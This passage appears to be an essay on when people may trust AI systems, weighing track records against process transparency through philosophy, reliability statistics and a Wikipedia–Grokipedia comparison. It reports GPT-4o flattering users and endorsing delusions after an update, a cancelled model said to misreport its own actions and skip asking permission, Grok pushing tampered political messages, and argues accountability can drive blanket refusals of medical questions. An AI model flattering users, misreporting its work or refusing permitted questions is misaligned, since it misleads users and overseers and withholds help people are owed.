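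Estlund says that a democratic procedure gives people moral reasons to obey, but that they may form their opinions about justice from whatever sources they think best. For example, a convict's sister who was with him on the night of the crime can go on believing that he is innocent, though she may not break him out of prison. Estlund's argument therefore shows at most when people should go along with a decision that rests on an AI system's answers, not that they should believe the system because its process is legitimate.

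### Explaining the use of power

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar applies this kind of argument to AI. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. A government that uses an algorithm to allocate welfare has this power, and so does a company whose software determines what millions of people read. Lazar asks what those with such power use it for, how they use it, and who gave them the right to use it.

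Good results answer only the "what" question. Lazar adds a publicity requirement when power is used to govern and the stakes are high. Any reasonably competent member of the community must be able to find out whether the powerful have the right to decide and are following proper rules. He imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, notifies only the people chosen, and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. The constable really was chosen but can't prove it, and Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the constable any authority over you.

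Those who hold power therefore have a duty to explain how they use it. Lazar thinks they owe this mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person a decision affects. They must be able to explain any decision if asked, but they don't have to explain each one as they make it. They can leave out the mathematics inside a model, but people need to know which rules and data the system used, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the input would have reversed the result, and which humans are responsible.

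Explanations of this kind can expose serious faults without anyone having to look inside a neural network. Australia's "Robodebt" system sent thousands of people notices to repay benefits. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year, so someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could seem to have been earning throughout. A class action brought this averaging rule to light, and Lazar says the system should not have applied it.

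Lazar's three questions roughly match a distinction that political scientists developed in debates about the European Union. Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, which depends on whether the people affected have a say, from output legitimacy, which depends on whether the results serve them well. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which concerns what happens in between, such as whether officials work openly and answer for what they do. For an AI system, input covers who chose its rules, throughput covers whether outsiders can follow and contest the way it reaches its answers, and output covers how good those answers are. Source A offers only output. Source B adds throughput, but its users had no more say in its rules than A's users had in theirs. (Surveys can show whether people *regard* a system as legitimate, which is a separate matter.)

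### An oracle that nobody can question

Suppose a machine answers any question that has a right answer. Independent checkers have tested a million of its answers and found 999,000 correct. Its accuracy is the same on every subject and never changes. Nobody can ask it for reasons, see how it works or appeal its answers.

A laboratory is testing 100,000 blood samples for a virus. The oracle will get about 100 wrong. The best ordinary test, which anyone can inspect and challenge, is 99% accurate and will get about 1,000 wrong. Choosing the ordinary test for its openness would give about 900 more people a false result, and very few of the people who gave samples would want that.

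Cases like this are a problem for anyone who makes openness a condition of justified reliance, as Karnatak and colleagues do. Taken literally, their framework implies the laboratory shouldn't rely on the oracle, which is hard to accept.

They could reply that the 100 people with wrong results have no way to object. But the oracle itself doesn't have to be answerable as long as the laboratory is. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) reviews research on accountability and reports four remedies that people expect after a public service fails: correcting the error, punishing those responsible, compensating the victims, and preventing a recurrence. The laboratory can retest anyone who doubts a result and compensate anyone harmed, but it can't promise that the same mistake won't recur, which is Lang's worry about opaque systems.

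Suppose a court uses the oracle to decide who is guilty. Among 10,000 defendants a year, it will make about 10 mistakes, while juries that are right 95% of the time will make about 500. Many people would still object to imprisoning someone without letting them hear the evidence or answer it, and this objection is the most persuasive case for the independent claim. But keeping juries for this reason means accepting about 490 more wrong verdicts every year, some of which put innocent people in prison.

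Courts could avoid much of this conflict by treating the oracle as a source of leads. If it names the culprit, the police can look for fingerprints and witnesses, and the defendant can contest those in the ordinary way. The conflict remains when the oracle's verdict is guilty and nobody can find other evidence. Estlund's view allows a court to acquit in those cases, since it doesn't require a legitimate procedure to be the most accurate one.

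Lazar would go further, pointing out that people have good reason to overthrow a wise and kindly dictator simply because he is a dictator. He also imagines someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do well. This person seems less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right, and Lazar thinks a community relying on opaque models is in a similar position. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the horoscope reader succeeds by luck. People who follow the oracle don't know why each answer is right, but its million checked answers give them an excellent reason to accept it.

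The oracle example also shows the limits of the evidential claim. If openness matters only as a sign of reliability, it adds nothing once the record is complete. Defenders of the claim should concede this and reply that no real AI system has a complete record. The oracle's record counts as complete only because, by assumption, the oracle never changes and is equally reliable on every subject.

For some important questions, nobody could compile a track record. Lazar's example is an algorithm that predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested if released before trial. If the judge keeps the defendant in custody because of the prediction, nobody will find out whether it was right. He contrasts this with medicine, where researchers can run trials and doctors generally want what their patients want.

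### Value judgements inside answers

The oracle answers only questions that have a right answer. But people ask AI systems many questions where an answer can be accurate in every sentence and still take a side.

Suppose a town is arguing about whether to close its high street to cars. One summary begins with the number of pedestrians hurt there last year and then mentions that some shopkeepers object. Another begins with the shopkeepers' fear of losing trade and then mentions that supporters cite safety. Every sentence in both could be true, so a test that scores each sentence as true or false would give them both full marks, but they would leave readers with different ideas of what the dispute is about. One such summary matters little, but if a single model gives the same one to everybody in town, its maker has some power over the debate, and people have reason to ask what instructions the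 model follows when it summarises a controversy.

A value judgement can also be hidden in a plain factual answer, because someone has to decide which kind of mistake is worse. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 people have a disease, and an AI system that screens for it has two possible settings:

| Setting | Sick people missed | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 5 | 990 | 90.1% |
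| Strict | 30 | 99 | 98.7% |

The strict setting is far more accurate overall because it avoids 891 false alarms, but it misses 25 more sick people than the sensitive setting. Which setting is better depends on whether missing one sick person is worse than frightening about 36 healthy ones, and nobody can learn that from a track record.

Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. Heather Douglas argues that the facts alone don't settle many of researchers' choices about method, so researchers have to consider what would happen if they were wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Torsten Wilholt concludes that people who rely on someone else's result also rely on that person to have weighed the possible errors as they would have. AI developers make the same kind of choice when they decide how high a model's confidence must be for it to give an answer instead of "I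 don't know".

A defender of track records can partly answer this point by publishing both error rates instead of a single accuracy figure. Patients and doctors could then see which error the system makes more often without knowing how it works. But when one setting has to serve everybody, somebody must choose it, and a record of past answers can't show who has the right to. The independent claim is strongest for questions like these, because they have no fully correct answer that a more accurate source could find.

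### When openness and accountability backfire

Other critics doubt that openness leads to honesty. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that transparency can increase deception, because people who know that everything they write will become public may "massage the truth". For example, a head teacher who expects a pupil's parents to read a reference will write one too bland to be informative.

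This is a good reason to distrust explanations a company writes about itself. It applies less to things outsiders can test, such as training data or an experiment they can rerun. Even then, outsiders may not understand what they are looking at, and *Seeing without knowing* warns against assuming that seeing a system is enough to understand and govern it.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks that O'Neill underestimated the harm. O'Neill worried that experts would invent reasons for public consumption, but Nguyen argues that they may also start to make worse decisions. Public transparency requires experts to justify themselves to non-experts, who often can't assess the real reasons. A paediatrician, for example, may see at a glance that a baby is ill without being able to say exactly how. The pressure to give reasons that outsiders can follow therefore distorts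 what experts say and do.

Nguyen gives the example of the National Endowment for the Arts, a US agency that funds theatre among other things. Members of Congress once accused it of mishandling money because the plays it supported had sold few tickets. Since Congress could check the sales, the agency couldn't fund a daring play and invent a commercial reason for it. It might have to consider only plays that would sell reasonably well, and then choose the best of those. In the worst case, its experts would come to choose plays because they would sell, and would no longer use their expertise at all.

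An AI developer might likewise replace a good system with a cruder one if patients had to be able to follow every reason behind a diagnosis. Letting qualified auditors inspect the system instead would help, because they can understand more of the real reasons. Nguyen agrees that inspection by experts does less harm, but it won't reassure people who distrust the whole profession. He also accepts that transparency exposes bias and corruption, and he sees no painless way to choose between the dangers of requiring it and the dangers of going without it.

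His argument also poses a problem for the track-record view. Most of his examples involve simple public scores, which are what a track record provides. Within about a decade of *US News & World Report* starting to rank law schools, most of the schools' administrators seem to have made the rankings their main goal. A company that trains its models to do well on a famous test may be making the same mistake.

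The philosopher Karen Frost-Arnold raises a similar worry in a 2014 article about the internet, where she argues that holding people to account for what they write can reduce the spread of true beliefs and make errors harder to detect. If an online encyclopedia required contributors to use their real names, it would deter some vandals, but it would also deter a nurse who knows that the article on her hospital's safety record is wrong and who could lose her job for correcting it. Cranefield and Oren cite earlier research suggesting that people who expect to have to account for themselves become more cautious about change and take fewer risks.

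Accountability could similarly stop an AI system from giving useful answers. If its maker is penalized for every wrong answer about medicines and gains nothing from a right one, the maker's safest policy is to have the system refuse all such questions, including those it would have answered correctly. Whoever holds the maker to account can reduce this danger by counting harmful refusals as failures too. The encyclopedia could also take responsibility for its articles as a publisher and let the nurse stay anonymous, though its editors would then have to check her correction themselves.

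## How much a track record proves, and what knowledge of the process adds

Unlike the oracle, real AI systems keep changing, and their records are shorter and cover some kinds of question better than others. Anyone who wants to trust a system because of its record therefore needs to know how much that record proves, and whether knowing about the production process can provide evidence that the record doesn't.

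### The rule of three

Suppose a system answers n test questions without a mistake. Its error rate may still be above zero, because a system that errs once in a thousand answers will usually get through a hundred questions unscathed. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent of one another, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't rule out satisfies

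(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, 300 correct answers in a row support the claim that a system errs less than 1% of the time. Supporting a claim of less than 1 error in 10,000 requires about 30,000 correct answers in a row.

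A system that errs 1% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of getting a perfect score on 300 questions by luck. If 20 companies each test such a system and only the one with a perfect score publishes its result, the published score is genuine but is much weaker evidence of reliability than it seems.

Most records contain mistakes. A system that gets 15 of 500 answers wrong has a measured error rate of 3%, the same as source A's. The standard error, which measures how much such a figure typically varies by chance, is √(0.03 × 0.97/500), or about 0.76 percentage points. Going roughly two standard errors either way gives a range of 1.5% to 4.5%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate when errors are rare, gives 1.8% to 4.9%. Longer tests narrow the range only slowly. With 60 wrong answers out of 2,000, Wilson's method still gives 2.3% to 3.8%.

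### Failures too rare to test for

An error rate of 1% is tolerable for recipes but not for aircraft controls. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that this requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

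They ask what an observer may conclude after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. If the observer starts out treating every failure rate as equally likely, the chance that the program will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has only an even chance of getting through the next 1,000 without failure. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, it would need a billion hours of flawless testing, or about 114,000 years.

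Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion with a different argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

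Fixing bugs as they turn up doesn't solve the problem, because the common ones appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on one experimental program and calculated that its developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Another idea is to have three teams write separate versions of a program and use the majority answer. This would work very well if the versions failed independently, but in an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Their agreement, like that of Goldman's blind follower, is therefore weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

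A chatbot's record may be easier to build than an aircraft's because testers can put questions to a chatbot much faster than they can fly an aircraft, but somebody also has to know the right answers. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that receives one input a day, but that testers can run ten times a second, would need only about 16 months of testing to meet the same target. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at their argument after 20 years and found that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about whether the tests mark outputs correctly had become more important.

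Suppose a company wants to show that its chatbot gives dangerous advice about drug doses less than once in a million answers. By the rule of three, the company needs three million answers without a dangerous one. Checking them at five minutes each would take a doctor 250,000 hours, or 125 years of full-time work. If the doctor also misjudges one answer in a thousand, those mistakes will far outnumber the dangerous answers the chatbot is allowed to give.

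People can still rely on a tested system for questions where an occasional error does little harm. Littlewood and Strigini deny ever setting a fixed limit on what tests can establish, since the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect.

Aviation authorities dealt with the problem by turning to process. Their software guidance required good engineering practice and documentation, but not a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance needed, because nobody had shown that good practice leads to failure rates that low. They preferred the approach of Britain's nuclear industry, under whose guidelines nobody should assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed greater reliability had to add separate safety mechanisms. Similarly, a hospital that can't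 prove its chatbot recommends safe doses can have a pharmacist check each prescription.

### Which questions the record covers

The arithmetic so far assumes that test questions resemble the ones people go on to ask. Suppose a system that advises tenants is right on 98% of common questions and 70% of rare ones. Its overall score depends on how many of each the testers include:

| Share of rare questions | System's overall score |
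|---|---|
| 10% | 95.2% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 100% | 70% |

Changing the mix of questions can also reverse a ranking. A rival that is right on 94% of both kinds loses to this system's 95.2% on the first test but beats it by ten points on the second. The rival scores higher whenever rare questions make up more than about 14% of the total. A large, honestly run test can therefore lead a charity whose clients mostly have unusual problems to choose the wrong system.

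A tenant with a rare question should ignore the 95.2% and look at the 70%. If the tenant lives on a houseboat, the score on houseboat questions seems even more relevant. But a reference class that fits the tenant's case more closely contains fewer answers, so its score is less reliable. If the test had five houseboat questions and the system got them all right, that would still be compatible with an error rate as high as 45%.

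Philosophers call this the reference class problem. People can classify a single event in many ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects the view that probabilities are frequencies and also versions of the other main interpretations, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief.

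A similar problem affects reliabilism, the theory of justified belief that Durán adapted from Goldman. Conee and Feldman (1998) point out that reliability is a tendency, so only lasting mechanisms, such as an eye, or repeatable types of process can have it. The particular chain of events that led someone to a belief happens only once, and it belongs to many types. In an example from PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism*, a person looking at a computer is using visual perception, visual perception under favourable conditions, and visual perception under those conditions at that place and time. These types may differ in reliability, so reliabilists face the generality problem of explaining which one determines whether the belief is justified.

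Durán's version inherits the problem, since several ranges of cases look equally appropriate for the houseboat tenant.

People can use a track record without finding the one correct class. Testers can publish separate scores for many groups of questions, and users can look for the features that change the error rate. Knowing how the system works helps them identify which differences could plausibly affect the answer, so they don't have to test every conceivable group. If the system answers by searching a library of housing law, and the library has nothing on boats, the tenant has a good reason to distrust its houseboat answers whatever its score on flats. The day of the week the tenant asks almost certainly doesn't matter.

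### An update to GPT-4o

A track record also applies only to the particular system that produced it. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the updated model praised almost any idea users proposed and even supported delusions. It also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

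A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when its staff tested them separately. One change added a reward signal, a score that training pushes a model to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

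The new version had a good record of its own before release. It did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive results from users. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

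By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives along with users' questions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The old version's record was no guide to how the new one would behave. User approval, the measure behind the new version's record, is a particularly bad test for flattery because people tend to approve of being flattered. Outsiders who knew about the thumbs-up signal might have suspected a problem, but OpenAI had not announced the update in advance and conceded that its release notes contained too little information.

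Still, this case only partly favors process over track record. OpenAI went ahead with the release even though its staff knew what they had changed and its published rules already discouraged flattery. Afterwards the company promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the measurements look good.

Successor models can also get worse in some ways while improving in others. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was less lazy but had become worse at telling users honestly what it had done and at asking permission before acting. This time the company found the problem before release.

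### A change to Grok's instructions

A system can change without any new training. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions in public on his social network X. At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody altered its system prompt. For hours afterwards, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, whose government strongly denies that this is happening. According to Newsday (2025), it did so in reply to questions about video games and the renaming of a streaming service.

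404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how Grok answered a baseball podcast's question about a player's statistics, then added a monologue about attacks on white farmers. A benchmark that scored only the statistics would have missed the problem. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got a similar reply when she posted a photo from a dog show and asked Grok whether it was true. Chatbots usually vary their wording and content, but Grok kept making nearly identical points, so she concluded that somebody had written the response into its instructions.

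xAI confirmed this nearly two days after the change. It said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had got around the company's review process. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that the company did not say who was responsible. Three months earlier, xAI had blamed another employee for an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

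Kachwala (2025) reported in *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* that xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. These process improvements address the right weakness. No test of Grok on May 13 could have revealed what somebody would do to it the next morning, but requiring two people to approve every change might have prevented it.

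It happened again less than two months later, on July 7, when a code update brought a set of old instructions back into use and Grok began producing antisemitic replies and praising Hitler. The altered code ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI traced the behaviour to several lines, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

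The software developer Simon Willison then found that this line did not appear in xAI's published prompt history. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he criticised the company for updating that history by hand and suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into use. Without some such assurance, outsiders may inspect instructions that the system isn't following.

### Putting process and record into one calculation

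Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine what people know about a process with what they learn from tests. People begin with a prior, which states how likely they think each possible error rate is before they see any results. A convenient family of priors is the Beta distribution. Someone whose prior is Beta(a, b) expects an error rate of a/(a + b). After seeing e errors and c correct answers, they should move to Beta(a + e, b + c), so they now expect

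(a + e) / (a + b + e + c).

Suppose an auditor has inspected a system's production process and starts with a Beta(1, 99) prior, which has an expected error rate of 1%. A newcomer knows nothing about the system and starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats every error rate as equally likely.

| Test results | Auditor expects | Newcomer expects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 50% |
| 100 answers, no errors | 0.50% | 0.98% |
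| 500 answers, 15 errors | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| 10,000 answers, no errors | 0.0099% | 0.0100% |
| The same 10,000, counted as 100 after an update | 0.50% | 0.98% |

The auditor's inspection is worth 98 error-free answers, the number that would move the newcomer from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(1, 99). That is a lot of evidence about a newly released system. After 10,000 error-free answers, the error rates the auditor and the newcomer expect differ by only about one in a million. If an update then makes those answers worth only 100 answers from the new version, the newcomer again expects about twice as many errors as the auditor.

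Judging well whether to count 10,000 answers as only 100 also takes knowledge of the process. An auditor who knows that the update only corrected a spelling mistake on the login page can keep counting all 10,000. A newcomer who knows only that something changed may cautiously count them as 100, and will then expect about 99 times as many errors as the auditor does. Knowing what an update changed can matter far more than the auditor's original prior did.

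Inspection can also lower trust. If the auditor had discovered that training rewarded the system for pleasing its users, a prior of Beta(5, 45) might be more suitable. That prior has an expected error rate of 10%, which 100 error-free answers would lower only to 3.3%. The newcomer's estimate is lower, at 0.98%, only because they don't know about the training.

The weakest part of the calculation is the auditor's starting figure of 1%. Openness and good documentation can't justify it by themselves. The best justification would be that other systems built in the same way have erred about 1% of the time, which is itself a track record. Even then, under Beta(1, 99), about one such system in 20 would err more than 3% of the time.

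Littlewood and Strigini doubted that developers had enough evidence of this kind. Suppose a method of writing software has produced a sufficiently reliable program all n times it was used, and nobody knew anything about the method beforehand. By the newcomer's formula, the chance that it will work next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten successes the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. The new project must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. In 2011 they still found little hard evidence that recommended practices made software more reliable.

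They also doubted that process evidence could make up for missing tests when the required failure rate is very low. One of their examples is a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing, whose makers want to claim that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. One prior that would support this claim requires the makers to believe, before any testing, that the program has a 46% chance of lasting that long. In the Beta calculation, someone who wants to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 error-free answers, and the auditor's inspection reduces that number by 98.

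The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that the error rate stays the same between known updates, and that the test questions are a fair sample of what people will ask. The tenancy system violates the last assumption unless common and rare questions each have a separate prior and record. The calculation also treats all errors alike, so a misspelt name counts as much as a fatal dose, and it ignores whether anyone will correct a mistake.

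The assumption of a constant error rate failed in Grok's case. Suppose any given answer has a 1% chance of coming from a secretly altered system, and an altered system is wrong half the time. The expected error rate is then at least 0.5%, even if the unaltered system has a perfect record over millions of answers. More tests of the unaltered system would not lower that figure, but better control over who can alter the system would.

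## Wikipedia and Grokipedia compared

A chatbot's record can go out of date overnight, but Wikipedia, the free online encyclopedia, has worked in much the same way since volunteers began writing it in 2001. Anyone can see how they produce its articles, and researchers have been scoring those articles since 2005, so readers can compare Wikipedia's process with its results. A rival, Grokipedia, launched in October 2025 with articles generated by the AI model Grok.

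### How volunteers write and police Wikipedia

On most Wikipedia pages, a reader who notices an error, such as the wrong height for a local dam, can click "edit", correct it and publish the change at once, without registering or proving any expertise.

Three policies limit what the new text may say. Verifiability requires that readers be able to trace a claim to a reliable published source, such as the water company's engineering report. The ban on original research rules out the walker's own measurement, however careful, and any new conclusion that an editor draws by combining sources. Neutral point of view means that if published sources disagree about whether the dam ruined the fishing, the article should describe the disagreement without taking a side. None of these policies directly requires a claim to be true, so a misprint in the engineering report would meet the verifiability policy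 even if the walker's correct measurement did not.

Wikipedia keeps the past versions of each article, and anyone can normally restore an older one. Editors who disagree argue on the article's public talk page. They can also put a banner at the top of the article to warn that it cites no sources, reads like an advertisement or contradicts itself. Other volunteers watch the list of recent changes for vandalism. Goodwin, in *The Authority of Wikipedia*, put their number at roughly 3,000 in 2009, when software already helped them undo most malicious edits quickly. By then bots were making about 16% of edits to the English edition, according to *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026).

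This process is open to inspection and challenge, but accountability is its weak point. About 40% of edits in 2007 came from people who chose to stay anonymous. One respected editor who claimed to be a tenured professor of theology was a 24-year-old community college dropout. *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia* (Fallis, 2008) quotes a warning that "no one stands officially behind" the accuracy of anything on the site. It also describes an article that falsely linked the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations, a claim that stayed up for over four months.

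Mehdizadeh and colleagues think the public edit history preserves some human accountability even when contributors are anonymous. The history helps people find and undo a bad edit, but it doesn't oblige anyone to compensate the person harmed.

### Studies of Wikipedia's accuracy

In 2005 the journal *Nature* sent experts pairs of science articles, one from Wikipedia and one from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, without telling them which was which. In the 42 pairs that produced usable reviews, the experts counted 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, an average of about four per article in Wikipedia and three in Britannica. They also found four serious errors in each encyclopedia.

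Britannica published a rebuttal, *Fatally Flawed*, in 2006. It disputed dozens of the errors, complained that *Nature* had not checked its reviewers' claims, and said that some reviewers had seen only excerpts, or text from other Britannica publications. It also denied that the result was close, since Wikipedia had about a third more errors. *Nature* refused to retract the article, replying that the reviewers didn't know which encyclopedia they were reading, so any mistakes they made applied to both. That is a good answer to the complaint about unchecked reviews but not to the one about excerpts, because an excerpt can leave out material that the full article includes.

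The tie on serious errors proves little. Even if one encyclopedia made three times as many serious errors as the other, a sample of eight such errors would split evenly about 9% of the time.

In 2008 the librarian Lucy Holman Rector checked nine Wikipedia articles on history and found them 80% accurate, compared with 95% to 96% for the other reference works she used. Two of the nine had major flaws. The same year, Clauson and colleagues compared Wikipedia's drug information with a professional database and found it narrower and less complete. Goodwin lists this among the studies that confirm her disappointment with Wikipedia's accuracy, but it found omissions and no factual errors in the answers Wikipedia gave. Similarly, in 2014 Kräenbring and colleagues compared articles on 100 drugs with pharmacology textbooks and found Wikipedia 99.7% accurate and 83.8% complete.

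A reader may take a wrong dose given in a drug article, but will probably look elsewhere if the article gives no dose. Omissions are more dangerous when readers can't notice them, for example when an article lists a drug's uses but leaves out a lethal interaction with another medicine.

No single figure sums up these results. Magnus (2009) concludes in *On Trusting Wikipedia* that it is a mistake to seek one verdict on the whole site because article quality varies so much. Volunteers have also kept editing since these studies appeared, so the scores are better evidence about Wikipedia's procedure than about the text a reader sees today.

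### Four philosophers on trusting Wikipedia

Fallis defends Wikipedia by its consequences. He asks whether people are more likely to acquire knowledge because Wikipedia exists, so he compares it with what they would use otherwise. For most people that would be some other free website, and Fallis thinks Wikipedia is more reliable than those. He also credits it with power, speed and fecundity, which are roughly how much people can learn from a source, how quickly, and how many of them can do so.

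These virtues could outweigh a deficit in reliability, as an invented example shows. A reader has 100 questions. A printed encyclopedia answers 40 of them and gets one wrong, while Wikipedia answers 90 and gets five wrong. The printed work is more reliable, at 97.5% against about 94%, but Wikipedia leaves the reader with 85 true beliefs instead of 39, and five false beliefs instead of one. The reader is worse off with Wikipedia only if a false belief does more than 11.5 times as much harm as a true one does good, which might be the case for questions about drug doses.

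This is a good argument for having Wikipedia, but it doesn't tell a reader whether to believe a particular claim in it. Magnus explains that people judge an unfamiliar claim by who makes it, whether it sounds like the work of someone who knows the subject, whether it is plausible, whether the source was right about things they could check, and whether other sources agree. All five methods are somewhat less reliable on Wikipedia. Its authors are often anonymous. Volunteers polish each other's prose, so a bad article can read like a good one. They also delete the absurd claims first, which leaves the plausible falsehoods. Different people may have written neighbouring paragraphs, so a reader who finds one correct learns little about the next. And many other websites copy Wikipedia, so, like Goldman's blind follower, they add no evidence by agreeing with it.

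Deborah Tollefsen, who has written about group testimony, suggests that readers trust the system rather than the person. This makes the anonymity less troubling, since people also trust a weather service without knowing who wrote the forecast. But a weather service decides what to publish, whereas Goodwin points out that a Wikipedia article is whatever its most recent editor chose to write or leave alone, so someone could have replaced years of work a minute ago. A sentence is therefore better evidence of what the system endorses if it has survived for years on a busy page, and readers can check its age in the edit history.

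Goodwin considers three grounds for trusting Wikipedia and rejects them all. Readers can't rely on the authors' expertise, because they don't know who the authors are. They can't rely on the wisdom of crowds, because nothing forces the final text to combine everyone's views, and in one study the most active 1% of editors made about half of all edits in a given month. Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of Wikipedia, also denied that it works by the wisdom of crowds. Finally, readers can't rely on their own experience with Wikipedia, because they seldom check what they read and are often disappointed when they know the subject.

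She trusts Wikipedia for what she calls pragmatic reasons. People deposit money in a bank because of contracts, courts and a government guarantee, not because they think the banker is wise. Similarly, Wikipedia's readers can see thousands of volunteers writing articles, debating rules and removing vandalism, and can infer that these volunteers care about getting things right. The published rules and debates also reassure readers that no embarrassing principles are hidden.

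Goodwin even thinks that warning banners should increase trust, and that more of them should increase it further, because they show how many people are watching. This is only partly right. Suppose 20 of 100 articles are bad, and editors put banners on 12 of the bad ones and 4 of the good ones. An article with a banner then has a 75% chance of being bad, while the chance for one without a banner falls from 20% to about 10%. So banners raise trust in the other articles, but only because editors put them on a larger share of bad articles than of good ones. If editors placed the same number of banners at random, readers would see as much work but learn nothing about which articles to believe.

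### Trusting a source for the first time

Another of Goodwin's objections to trust based on experience is that experience can't explain why anyone's first visit to Wikipedia was reasonable, even if it now justifies going back. Wikipedia was new, whereas Britannica had been in print for more than two centuries, so readers had plenty of evidence about it.

Goodwin's objection to relying on experience applies only to a person's own experience, so it doesn't rule out relying on other people's measurements. Somebody who first opened Wikipedia in 2006 could have read the *Nature* study beforehand, just as a patient can choose a surgeon by the results of earlier operations. If the objection applied to track records in general, it would be a serious problem for the argument that proven reliability is enough.

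As Goodwin herself says, people can also consult a source without believing it. Wikipedia's earliest visitors in 2001 could look up their home town and check in a minute whether the article was right. Her objection is strongest when someone has to believe a new, untested source on a question they can't check themselves.

In that situation, a reader may have only knowledge of the process to go on. But Goodwin accepts that effort and sincerity are not enough. She says she wouldn't consult an encyclopedia whose devoted editors had based it on secret books from a lost civilisation. Her confidence in Wikipedia's rules therefore depends on believing that citing published sources works better, and the best reason to believe that, as with scientific vetting, is the method's past results.

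### An encyclopedia written by Grok

xAI launched Grokipedia on October 27, 2025, as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considered biased. It had about 885,000 articles at launch and more than six million by August 2026. Readers can't edit them. They can suggest changes, and a language model decides whether to accept each one, as Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, describe. Grok can also revise articles without being asked.

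Grokipedia began largely as a copy of Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded 883,858 of the launch articles and found that 56% carried a notice that their content was adapted from Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice were copies too. The entry on an Indian power station repeated Wikipedia's ungrammatical statement that it was "Commissioned on 1996". Any accuracy score for Grokipedia's launch version would therefore partly measure the work of Wikipedia's volunteers.

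Grok tended to rewrite pages on which volunteers had already done a lot of work. Hadad and colleagues found that it was more likely to rewrite pages with many references and recent editing disputes, and Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Wikipedia's highest-rated articles were much less likely to carry the notice.

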